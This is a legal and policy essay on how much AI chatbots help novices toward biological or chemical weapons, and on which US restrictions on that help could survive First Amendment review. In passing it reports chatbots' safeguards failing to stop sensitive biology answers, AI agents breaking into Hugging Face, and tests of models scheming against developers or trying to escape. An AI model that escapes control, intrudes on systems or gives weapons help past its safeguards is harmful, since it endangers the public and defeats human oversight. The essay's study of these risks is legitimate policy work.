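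Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments a set of hard biosecurity problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with AI models and with the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each worked under only one of the two conditions. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the tests without AI, and novices using AI outscored them on three.

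This is the best evidence against the simple version of the library argument. The people without AI had the whole public internet and plenty of time, but they still did much worse. Information can be public but out of reach for someone who doesn't know the right terms or can't tell which papers are relevant.

For a virology design task, the researchers gave the novices the key scientific paper at the start. They think this probably left less room for AI to help. The AI models did not have the paper and had to find suitable sources themselves.

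The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices were evidently not getting the best out of the models, and people with more practice might do better. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But the researchers scored answers to test questions, and making a weapon takes much more than answering such questions correctly.

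Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, got a different result when they asked 527 people with limited training in the relevant sciences to write whole plans for fictional attack scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Some planned with an ordinary search engine, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and some planned without the model and used it the next day to improve their work. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

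The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only radiological plans met this standard. The model gave no material uplift for biological weapons. For chemical weapons, it helped people revise the non-scientific parts of their plans but did not improve the science. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a second test the uplift for radiological plans no longer met the standard.

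Experts also rated the instruction as at least equal to an expert's in 69 percent of the AI-assisted chemical plans and 19 percent of the biological ones. So a model can give expert-level instruction without making a non-expert's plan much better than one made with a search engine. That supports the library argument, although Amazon was testing its own model and set a demanding threshold. The two studies may have reached different results because of their models, tasks or thresholds, and nobody has run the same test on both sets of participants.

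### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest test of AI coaching took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research group Active Site ran. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions to teach themselves a series of tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials.

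Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 people could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other 77 people could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were turned off, so they could not explain any poor results in the AI group.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). Forecasters, including biology experts, had expected about 27 percent to complete them with AI and 12 percent without it.

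The other results were more favorable to AI. More of the AI group succeeded at four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

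Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. It is good evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models but weak evidence against a moderate one.

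The group with AI and the group without it both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Skeptics took the trial as support for their view that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot easily put into words. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, has compared a virus to a Swiss watch and asked whether a do-it-yourselfer could take the watch apart and put it back together. If hands-on skill is the obstacle, better chatbots won't make much difference.

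In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, offered another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They read the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for the hardest early task, which required people to choose the right materials and method before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 ended up with both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of them completed the task.

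About half of the 60 got a decision wrong that they could have made at a desk, and the models had often given them bad advice. Of those who chose correctly, 41 percent succeeded, far above the headline result. Some of those who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway, and those who chose correctly may have been more careful, so 41 percent is probably too high an estimate for the whole group.

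Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so the trial's result is probably out of date for current models. Measuring how much better novices would do with a newer model would take another trial, and no published laboratory trial seems to have tested the 2026 models.

Another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* by Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that skeptics treat very different skills as one. A beginner can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure can take years of experience. It adds that the easiest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The cell-growing results fit the point about learning, since more than half the people without AI completed that task. But this also weakens the case that AI is to blame, because if people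 can learn basic skills from videos, AI adds less to that learning, and its main contribution would have to be expert judgment.

AI models still seem weak at some kinds of expert judgment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked each what experiment to run next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. Given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The tasks did not involve weapons, and because the criteria came from what the laboratory had actually decided, an agent might lose marks for a different but sensible choice.

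### What the developers concluded

AI companies have run tests that outsiders cannot repeat, and some have tightened their safeguards as a result. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections than its earlier models. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials had found notable uplift for novices working out how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this finding contributed to the decision. Anthropic said at the time that it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need the protections, but had not established that it was.

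In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems said he expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level, and OpenAI was worried about "novice uplift" (Fortune, 2025). In July, the company said that its new ChatGPT Agent could help novices create biological threats (Nolan, 2025). It described its safeguards as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

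These warnings are weaker evidence than they sound, though a government defending a restriction would certainly quote them. A company can reasonably add safeguards against a danger it only suspects, but the government has to prove a danger before it can restrict speech. Companies also have reasons both to exaggerate the power of their products and to play down the risks. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* recounts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that fall, even though employees kept finding problematic answers.

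### The press investigations of 2026

Two newspapers obtained evidence of the answers chatbots actually gave. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) drew on more than a dozen conversations between scientists and leading chatbots. Some of the scientists had tested models for AI companies. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said that one chatbot gave him parts of an attack plan that he had not thought to ask about.

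The newspaper showed the conversations to seven experts. One found some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Palacios was also more worried about experienced people than about amateurs. The companies replied that the answers lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. It also said its biologists had found some of the answers harmless and publicly available.

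These conversations show that safeguards sometimes fail, but they are weak evidence of how much risk AI adds, because they include no comparison with what the same scientist could have found in a library. The questioners were also experts who knew what to ask and could recognize a good answer. One scientist received a long set of instructions and found them partly wrong. A beginner might not notice the errors, but the scientist still thought the instructions could help someone dangerous.

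In July the Wall Street Journal reported that, since the summer of 2025, hundreds of ordinary users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and some had received step-by-step answers that a high-school student could follow. Experts who reviewed the exchanges judged some of them accurate enough to be deadly, as Pearl (2026) recounts in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the newspaper that it notifies them when it sees a credible danger, and that most of the questions were about poisons.

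The large share of questions about poisons matters for the library argument. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models, and he may be right about simple poisons. The Minnesota anti-tax group learned from a pamphlet how to make ricin. The New York Times reported that police accused a physician in India of trying to extract ricin, and that he had consulted ChatGPT and Google's AI search. OpenAI replied that the information he wanted was already online. A chatbot may still have saved him time.

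A weapon that could start an epidemic is much harder to make, and following a pamphlet would not be enough to make one. AI could therefore help more with this kind of weapon, but its user would also still face more obstacles.

### What nobody has measured

Researchers cannot ethically give volunteers a dangerous pathogen to see whether a chatbot helps them make a weapon, so every study uses a substitute, such as a test question, a written plan or a harmless virus. In Active Site's trial, the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would need to obtain equipment and ingredients without attracting attention. Participants in Amazon's study had to plan for this on paper, but none tried to buy anything.

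The studies also do not measure how many people want to carry out such an attack. Paid students have no wish to hurt anyone, and they may give up sooner than a determined attacker would. The hundreds of ChatGPT users could have included novelists, bored teenagers and people planning a murder, but the published accounts do not include the number in each group.

Most trials have focused on novices, who may not be the people AI helps most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. Governments with weapons programs already have libraries, laboratories and trained staff. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, wants to keep the most capable models away from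 researchers in Russia, China and North Korea, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. He worries about what AI adds to expertise, which trials with novices cannot measure.

### How far the library argument still holds

The argument is still strong for individual facts. Banning a chatbot from stating a fact that is in every toxicology textbook would do little to prevent an attack and would deprive many nurses, students and worried parents of an answer.

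The argument that the information is already public is weaker when AI helps people find and assemble scattered facts. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with AI did far better than novices with the internet, and a court could not dismiss that difference just because every fact was public. Amazon's study suggests otherwise for complete biological plans, so the advantage may shrink as the task gets closer to a real attack.

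A library was never a good comparison for AI coaching. The best trial found at most a modest benefit, but it tested models that are now more than a year old, and a later analysis of its participants' mistakes gives good reason to expect more from current models. A lawyer challenging a restriction can no longer rely on the 2024 studies to show that chatbots add nothing, but a government lawyer still cannot cite a laboratory trial in which AI turned novices into capable virus makers. Both would have even less evidence to cite on chemical weapons, because most of the research has been about biology.

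## Which restrictions on AI weapons assistance could survive a free-speech challenge

The evidence on how much AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons is too mixed to show in advance whether a court would uphold a restriction on that help. The form of the restriction matters at least as much as this evidence, because the First Amendment does not apply to some restrictions and makes others almost impossible to defend.

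Suppose three people ask the same chatbot the same question about laboratory work that could contribute to a vaccine or to a biological weapon. A good answer would include information they could not have found in a library.

- A plotter has already told the chatbot that he wants to kill people, and an employee of the company has read the conversation.
- An anonymous user has given no reason for asking.
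- A vaccine researcher needs the answer for her work, and her university can confirm who she is.

All three would get the same answer, but only the plotter is known to want it for an attack. The anonymous user is the hardest to deal with, because he could be a curious student or another plotter.

### Safeguards a company chooses for itself

A restriction is easiest to defend when a company adopts it on its own. The company can refuse all three people, or refuse the first two and help the researcher once her university vouches for her. None of them can sue it under the First Amendment, which binds only the government. The editors of Science and Nature had the same freedom when American officials asked them to cut details from the H5N1 papers.

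A law can restrict access to information more than an AI company's refusal does. A researcher whom one company refuses can still try another company, a colleague or a journal, and a law could close off those routes too. This is the reply to the best objection, which is that a few companies answer so many people's questions that their refusals can keep the public ignorant as effectively as a law.

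A safeguard stops being a private choice when officials coerce the company into adopting or dropping it. In March 2026 Anthropic sued the federal government over pressure to drop some of its safeguards. The company had refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and said that no military contractor could do business with it. *A First Amendment Right Not To Use AI for Evil?* (Brown, 2026) recounts the complaint, in which Anthropic accused the administration of punishing it for protected speech.

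FIRE, the libertarian Cato Institute and other groups filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that the First Amendment protects Claude itself as well as what Anthropic's leaders say about it. They wrote that "Claude is fundamentally expressive" and that the Pentagon wanted to change what Claude "must and may say, analyze, and refuse".

Law professors disagreed about this argument. Jess Miers of the University of Akron supported it, arguing that developers make editorial choices when they select training data. Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota thought accepting it would make large parts of the economy impossible to regulate. He accepted that AI output is often protected, because people have a right to receive it, but he saw a military system's output mainly as conduct. He added that the government must be free to reject a tool because it dislikes the output.

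Rozenshtein seems right that the government, as a customer, is free to choose whom it buys from, but ending a contract is much milder than telling other companies to avoid Anthropic. As Brown notes, a court could rule for Anthropic without deciding whether Claude's output is speech, because the company's public statements about AI safety are clearly protected and the government may not retaliate for them.

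The brief's argument would also cover a refusal to help make a biological weapon, although the dispute was not about such weapons. One company could use the argument to resist officials who wanted to weaken that refusal, and another could use it to challenge a law requiring the refusal, since that law would also dictate what a model must not say.

### Punishing knowing help

18 U.S.C. 842(p) already makes it a crime to teach someone to make a biological or chemical weapon while knowing that he plans to use the lesson for violence. The company could face this charge only for helping the plotter, whose plan an employee has read, and it can answer the other two people freely. If it keeps helping the plotter, it is in much the same position as Christopher Arthur, who taught an informant to make explosives.

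This law has a strong chance of surviving a challenge because the appeals court in Arthur's case treated such teaching as speech integral to criminal conduct, which does not get strict scrutiny. Judge Gregory raised the best objection, that a speaker who has no wish to help can become a criminal because of someone else's intentions. That objection is weaker here because a company that learns of a plot can close one account without denying answers to anyone else.

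### Who knows anything when a model answers

The harder problem is that companies rarely have this kind of knowledge. When a plotter asks a chatbot for help, the model processes his words but is not a legal person. The engineers who trained it have never heard of him, and the company takes his subscription money without anyone reading what he writes. Prosecutors can charge him if he starts making a weapon, but the chatbot can still answer the next plotter.

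A court could treat everything the model processes as something the company knows, as courts already do with much of what employees learn at work. But the company would then "know" the contents of every conversation on its service, and the requirement of knowledge would no longer protect it. Like the bookseller in *Smith v. California*, it would have good reason to offer less. It would probably block whole subjects, and the researcher would not get her answer.

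A better approach is to ask whether a person at the company knew. Many companies use software to flag alarming conversations, and employees review some of them. Once an employee has read a credible plan, there is no need to decide whether a machine can know something. The drawback is that a careful company takes on more legal risk because it learns about more plots, and it could avoid that risk by never looking.

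The doctrine of willful blindness reduces this problem a little. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant can count as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine might cover a company that switched off its alerts about a particular user because it feared what they would show. It probably would not cover a company that never built an alert system, because that company would have no belief about any particular user.

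Legislators could require companies to monitor users, but then software, and sometimes employees, would have to examine the private conversations of many innocent people. Monitoring also would not help with open-weight models, because someone plotting an attack could run the model on his own computer, where the developer would not see his questions.

State and federal legislators have mostly avoided the problem of proving what a company knew about a particular user by regulating how the company manages the overall risk from its models.

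### Duties to assess, report and undergo audits

California's legislature tried this first with Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models instead of the riskiest uses. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) praised for "basic transparency and safety requirements for the largest AI companies". New York followed with the RAISE Act. In Congress, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July.

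| Measure | Weapons harm | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties | Write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire auditors, and hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk of such harm | Vetoed September 29, 2024 |
| SB 53, California | "Expert-level assistance" with making or releasing such a weapon, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents to the state | In force since January 1, 2026 |
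| RAISE Act, New York | Close to SB 53 after amendments | Close to SB 53, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Signed December 2025, due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, federal | Assistance with such a weapon, or a cyber weapon, that "is not publicly available", with SB 53's thresholds | Duties like SB 53's, plus registration, yearly audits and, for the largest developers, continuing review by licensed assessors | Still a bill |

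The state laws have become less restrictive over time. SB 1047 would have stopped a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar rule, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the rule. Illinois lawmakers later passed a bill to increase transparency about the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

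President Trump has threatened to sue states over their AI laws, but Fortune (2026) found no sign by mid-June that his administration had done so. The FRONTIER Act could affect state laws more, because it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risks.

That bill has made little progress. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor, had wanted a committee vote that month and new language on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11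 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 19, three other members released only an outline of separate legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). The FRONTIER Act does not seem to have reached a vote, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January.

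The California and federal texts all address the library argument by excluding already public information from their definitions of harm. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in other sources. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

The difference matters for the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial, who could not make good use of facts on the public internet. An ordinary person probably could not find a fact buried in a specialist journal, so SB 1047 might have covered an answer that repeated it. The later wording does not cover that answer, but it seems to cover one that pulls together ten papers for a beginner, because no library holds the information in that form. It clearly covers advice about a particular failed experiment.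 A company also cannot excuse its model's answer because a rival's model gives the same one.

Under all of these duties, the company still decides what to tell each of the three people. Any First Amendment problem comes from forcing the company to speak, since it must publish its safety plans and its assessment of the danger. Courts apply a lenient test when the government requires a business to state plain, uncontroversial facts about its products, and a much stricter one when it requires the business to state opinions.

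The best objection relies on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court blocked part of a California social media law. The law made companies report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and the court held that this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is also a matter of opinion, and that the state is making it criticize its own model's speech.

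A state can reply that it is asking for facts about a product. Whether a model helped volunteers with a biology task is a factual question, and helping someone make nerve gas is not politically controversial in the way that misinformation is. SB 53 also lets each developer design its own framework. The FRONTIER Act would let developers remove details from a published report to protect public safety, and would not punish them for reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

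The federal bill's assessors are more open to challenge. They would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department would license them and could revoke an assessor's license if models it had approved proved inadequate. An assessor therefore has reason to recommend that models refuse more requests than the danger justifies, and the anonymous user would have no official order to challenge. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from using informal notices to frighten book distributors. The bill's narrow definition of catastrophic risk makes this kind of pressure less likely. But the bill leaves it to later regulations to settle when a developer has to adopt a correction, so the outcome would depend heavily on how the department wrote them.

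Large developers would also have to register and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model. This requirement resembles licensing, but the bill gives officials no power to reject a registration because of a model's output.

### Limits on biological data

Another approach is to exclude the most dangerous biological data from a model's training data, so that the model never learns some of the information it would otherwise have to withhold. OpenAI endorsed bills on biological data in 2026. Whether such a law would survive a free-speech challenge depends mainly on whose data it controls.

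The government has wide freedom to restrict access to its own databases. The NIH already makes scientists apply for access to some human genetic records, and it could treat data on dangerous viruses the same way. Data that grantees produce would fall under the rules on funding conditions, which were unsettled even in the H5N1 dispute.

Privately funded data is different, because a rule against publishing it restricts the scientist's speech directly. If she needed an official's permission first, the rule would be a prior restraint. *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, the case about doctors' prescription records, suggests that calling the material "data" would not save the law if the government's real purpose was to suppress ideas. A rule about a few kinds of dangerous measurements would have a more respectable purpose, but the government would still have to show that the rule was narrow.

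If the data were withheld, the chatbot would probably give the plotter and the anonymous user worse answers. The vaccine researcher could apply for access. Her best objection is that someone has to run the application system, and none existed for the flu papers in 2012. Small laboratories and foreign scientists could wait a long time. The reply is that most biological data would stay open and nobody would lose the right to discuss it. But no law can recall data people have already downloaded, so the limits would work best for discoveries not yet published.

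### A ban on certain answers

Congress could simply prohibit chatbots from giving certain answers. None of the four measures in the table does this.

A ban would restrict all three users as listeners and, if courts treat companies as speakers, the companies' speech too. It would also be content-based. Mark and Scher (2025), who work for two AI-safety organizations, accept in *Governing AI R&D* that a rule requiring filters for biological-weapons instructions would probably have to pass strict scrutiny.

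Mark and Scher think a law restricting AI weapons assistance could survive a free-speech challenge. In 2015, the Supreme Court upheld Florida's ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money, and said that "narrowly tailored" does not mean "perfectly tailored". Mark and Scher suggest basing the legal definition of dangerous output on the categories that AI companies already use in their safety policies, which would help show that the law was precise.

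They also rely on *Holder*, the material-support case, because the Court upheld a restriction without proof that any attack was imminent. The case helps show that preventing terrorism is a compelling interest, which few people would dispute, but it doesn't help much with the anonymous user, who has no known link to a listed group.

Mark and Scher suggest, less convincingly, that preventing a model from giving weapons instructions is more like banning conduct than banning speech. They wrote before the Supreme Court decided *Chiles*, in which Colorado made a similar argument about therapy and lost. A written answer for a person to read looks at least as much like speech as a counseling session does.

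The best objection to a ban is that other laws do less damage to speech. The law on knowingly giving help already covers the plotter's case, and the researcher has a good reason to ask, so the ban would mainly add restrictions on anonymous users, most of whom mean no harm. A challenger would ask why Congress had not started with controls on laboratory supplies. The government could reply that such controls can fail, and that it cannot identify an anonymous plotter until he acts. But the government would need evidence that chatbots substantially help such people, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models does not provide it.

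Congress could protect researchers by letting AI companies answer questions from verified scientists. But a challenger could compare verification to the rule struck down in *Lamont*, which required readers to return a card to receive foreign propaganda. The government's best reply is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law requiring pornography websites to check visitors' ages. The Court treated the burden on adults as incidental because minors have no right to see such material. By the same reasoning, if a plotter has no right to weapons assistance, the burden of credential checks on researchers might be acceptable. The comparison is imperfect because almost any adult can prove his age, while a self-taught biologist may have no institution to vouch for him.

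A ban on AI weapons assistance is most likely to survive a free-speech challenge if it covers only substantial help with weapons capable of mass killing, exempts public information, and gives researchers a quick way to get access to that help. A ban on discussing dangerous viruses or poisons would almost certainly be struck down.

### Licensing before release

Mark and Scher are more interested in requiring government approval before a company releases a model, which they compare to the approval that aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors need. If the First Amendment covers models, however, requiring a license to release one is a prior restraint, and courts have never accepted that kind of approval requirement for newspapers.

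The Supreme Court allows some licensing of speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a theater owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, and the Court overturned his conviction because the censors could delay a film too long without a judge's approval. From this and later cases, Mark and Scher draw four requirements: the standards must be clear, the decision must be prompt, applicants must have access to a court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

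These requirements would not apply to a content-neutral licensing rule. Mark and Scher think some safety tests would count as content-neutral because they measure dangerous conduct, such as a model seeking power or scheming against its developer. That is plausible for a test of whether a model tries to escape its developer's computers, but much less so for a test of whether it will explain how to make a weapon, which a company can pass only by changing what the model says. Mark and Scher admit that this kind of training can also affect answers on other subjects, citing research in which models trained to write insecure code became malicious in unrelated conversations.

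The best objection to licensing is that it withholds far more speech than necessary. While the government reviewed one model's information about viruses, the public would lose the model's help with everything else, including most of the vaccine researcher's ordinary questions. An agency could withhold less by approving the model for general use while it reviewed the biology.

Clear standards may also conflict with speed. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from several ordinary procedures, including public comment on new rules, because approval of a single request for information from companies can take up to 208 days. These exemptions would help the agency keep its tests current with new models, but developers would find it harder to know in advance what their models have to pass. The first requirement is meant to prevent that uncertainty. Mark and Scher are more convincing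 when they argue that Congress has to authorize any such scheme explicitly, since the Supreme Court no longer lets agencies claim major new powers under vague old laws.

For now, federal review is voluntary. In 2026 Trump signed an order setting up agency reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, from The Daily Signal, described the order as asking some companies to give the government 30 days with a model before release. Companies can decline, so the order does not create a licensing requirement. After what happened to Anthropic, though, a company might reasonably worry about the consequences of declining.

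The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", though it would not require a license for each model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing before the department, which would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly on new findings. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

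If a model's answers are speech, these provisional orders are the part of the bill most likely to fail. In general, no court could review one until the Secretary had issued a final order. The bill makes an exception for claims that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but that exception does not clearly cover a company that accepts the law and says that one order violates its rights. Judge Warren's order against The Progressive lasted longer, but it came from a court rather than the executive branch.

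The bill also sets a weaker standard of imminence than Justice Stewart did. He wanted proof that the damage itself would be immediate. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk must exist now or soon, but the deaths could be years away.

The Secretary could answer some of these objections with a narrow order, because the bill allows orders that apply only to certain users or purposes, or only while specified safeguards are missing. For example, an order could stop a company from giving advanced laboratory help to unverified users but leave the rest of the model available. The researcher would still get her answer, while the plotter and the anonymous user would not. The government could defend such an order much more easily than a complete shutdown.

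### A ban on publishing weights

A ban on open weights would stop developers from publishing models for anyone to run. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, which people write and discuss in readable code, but not the weights, which instruct a machine. If courts agree, this ban would be easier to defend than a ban on answers. If courts instead see weights as a way of sharing research, or the ban as aimed at a model's answers, they could apply intermediate or strict scrutiny.

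The best objection to a ban on publishing model weights is that it applies to every user alike. A company running its own chatbot can refuse someone planning an attack and still help a researcher, but the ban keeps the weights from both, and from every scientist who wants to study how the model works. The ban also cannot bind foreign developers, so an attacker could download one of their models instead.

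The government would reply that it has no narrower way to control a model once people can run it on their own computers, because someone planning an attack can remove the safeguards and ask questions that nobody else will see. This argument for a ban is strong if the model gives substantially more help than anything already available for download, but weak if it only matches other models. A ban based on tests of how much a model helps with weapons would therefore be easier to defend than one based on the model's size.

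Mark and Scher again cite *Holder*, arguing that a dangerous open model would save terrorists effort and resources, much as the Court feared that lessons in negotiation would. This comparison is also weaker because no listed group is involved, and the same reasoning would apply to a public chemistry course.

The FRONTIER Act does not ban open weights. A developer that released the weights of an existing model would have to publish a new report if the release called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. An emergency order could stop the developer from distributing the model further, and would also cover modified versions. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

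### Classifying AI research

Government-imposed secrecy for private scientists' AI research is the restriction most likely to fail. Mark and Scher discuss it because better training methods could help others build dangerous models. Their example is the Atomic Energy Act, including its "born secret" rule.

Such a law would stop scientists who had never worked for the government from publishing papers, which are clearly speech. Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to treat enforcement as a classic prior restraint and to demand proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They point out that the government in the *Progressive* case could cite a weapon whose power everyone had seen, while AI had caused no comparable destruction when they wrote in September 2025. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that AI agents can do real damage, but not that publishing a particular training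 method would surely lead to deaths.

The best reply is Judge Warren's argument that some mistakes cannot be undone, but it is weaker here than it was for the hydrogen bomb. A paper on training methods is several steps away from a weapon, because someone would have to use it to train a model, get useful instructions from the model and then carry them out. The same paper might also help someone build a better medical model or safeguard.

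Secrecy would also be harder to enforce than it was for nuclear research, because one researcher can test many AI ideas on an ordinary computer and send the results abroad in seconds. Mark and Scher recall that Leo Szilard urged nuclear physicists to keep useful results from Nazi Germany, and that they began withholding papers before the government imposed any secrecy. AI companies can also choose to withhold their own research without raising a First Amendment problem.

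Classification would also do almost nothing about the three people's question, because they are asking about biology and the chatbot that can answer them already exists.

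## What civil-liberties groups say about AI weapons assistance

Civil-liberties groups bring or support many of the lawsuits that test restrictions on speech, so it matters which restrictions on AI weapons assistance they would accept. Of nine such groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) has addressed the subject most directly. In 2024 it argued that nobody had clearly shown that AI models increased the danger of chemical or biological weapons, and it told the government which kinds of rules courts would be more likely to uphold. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) commented on a California bill that covered these weapons, but it asked legislators to focus on a different part of the bill. In September 2026 Public Knowledge, a Washington technology policy group, called for binding federal safety standards that were not specific to weapons.

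The positions of the other six are less clear. The ACLU, FIRE, TechFreedom, the Cato Institute, New America's Open Technology Institute and The Future of Free Speech have all discussed AI, but mostly in connection with discrimination, open models or free speech in general. Some may have addressed weapons in less prominent documents. Their general views on chatbots don't show whether they would oppose limits on weapons assistance, because a group can believe that chatbot answers are speech and still accept a narrow rule against helping people make nerve gas.

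### EFF and the first California bill

California's SB 1047 would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to help researchers and smaller developers compete with the largest companies. It would also have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. In March 2024, EFF (2024) wrote to the chair of the state senate's judiciary committee that its position was "support if amended". It wanted the bill to focus on CalCompute, in effect asking the committee to drop most of the safety rules.

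EFF wrote that asking developers to assess the harm their systems could do "is good practice and should be standard", but it thought many of the bill's terms were too vague. The bill did not define a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model, which it counted as a safety incident unless a user had requested the behavior. It also listed several hazardous capabilities and then any other threat of comparable severity. EFF asked who would decide what was comparable, and how. It expected unclear rules to favor the corporations that could spend the most on working out how to comply.

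EFF also objected to criminal penalties for developers who declared a model safe and turned out to be wrong. It considered this a harsh punishment for "failing to predict the future correctly", and doubted that a 30-day grace period for honest mistakes would help much, because problems might take longer to appear. It added that developers cannot control what people do with a model after its release.

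EFF illustrated this with an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a malicious link, reads like any other email. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never processes. A developer would therefore have to stop its model from writing any emails to stop it from writing phishing emails.

Another part of the bill would have made operators of large computing clusters collect personal information about their customers, keep records for seven years and give them to the state on request. Operators would also have needed a way to shut down a model. EFF thought the bill was unclear about when officials could demand any of this, and feared "troublesome government control" over models with lawful uses. It also complained that focusing on long-term catastrophes distracted from harm AI was already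 causing.

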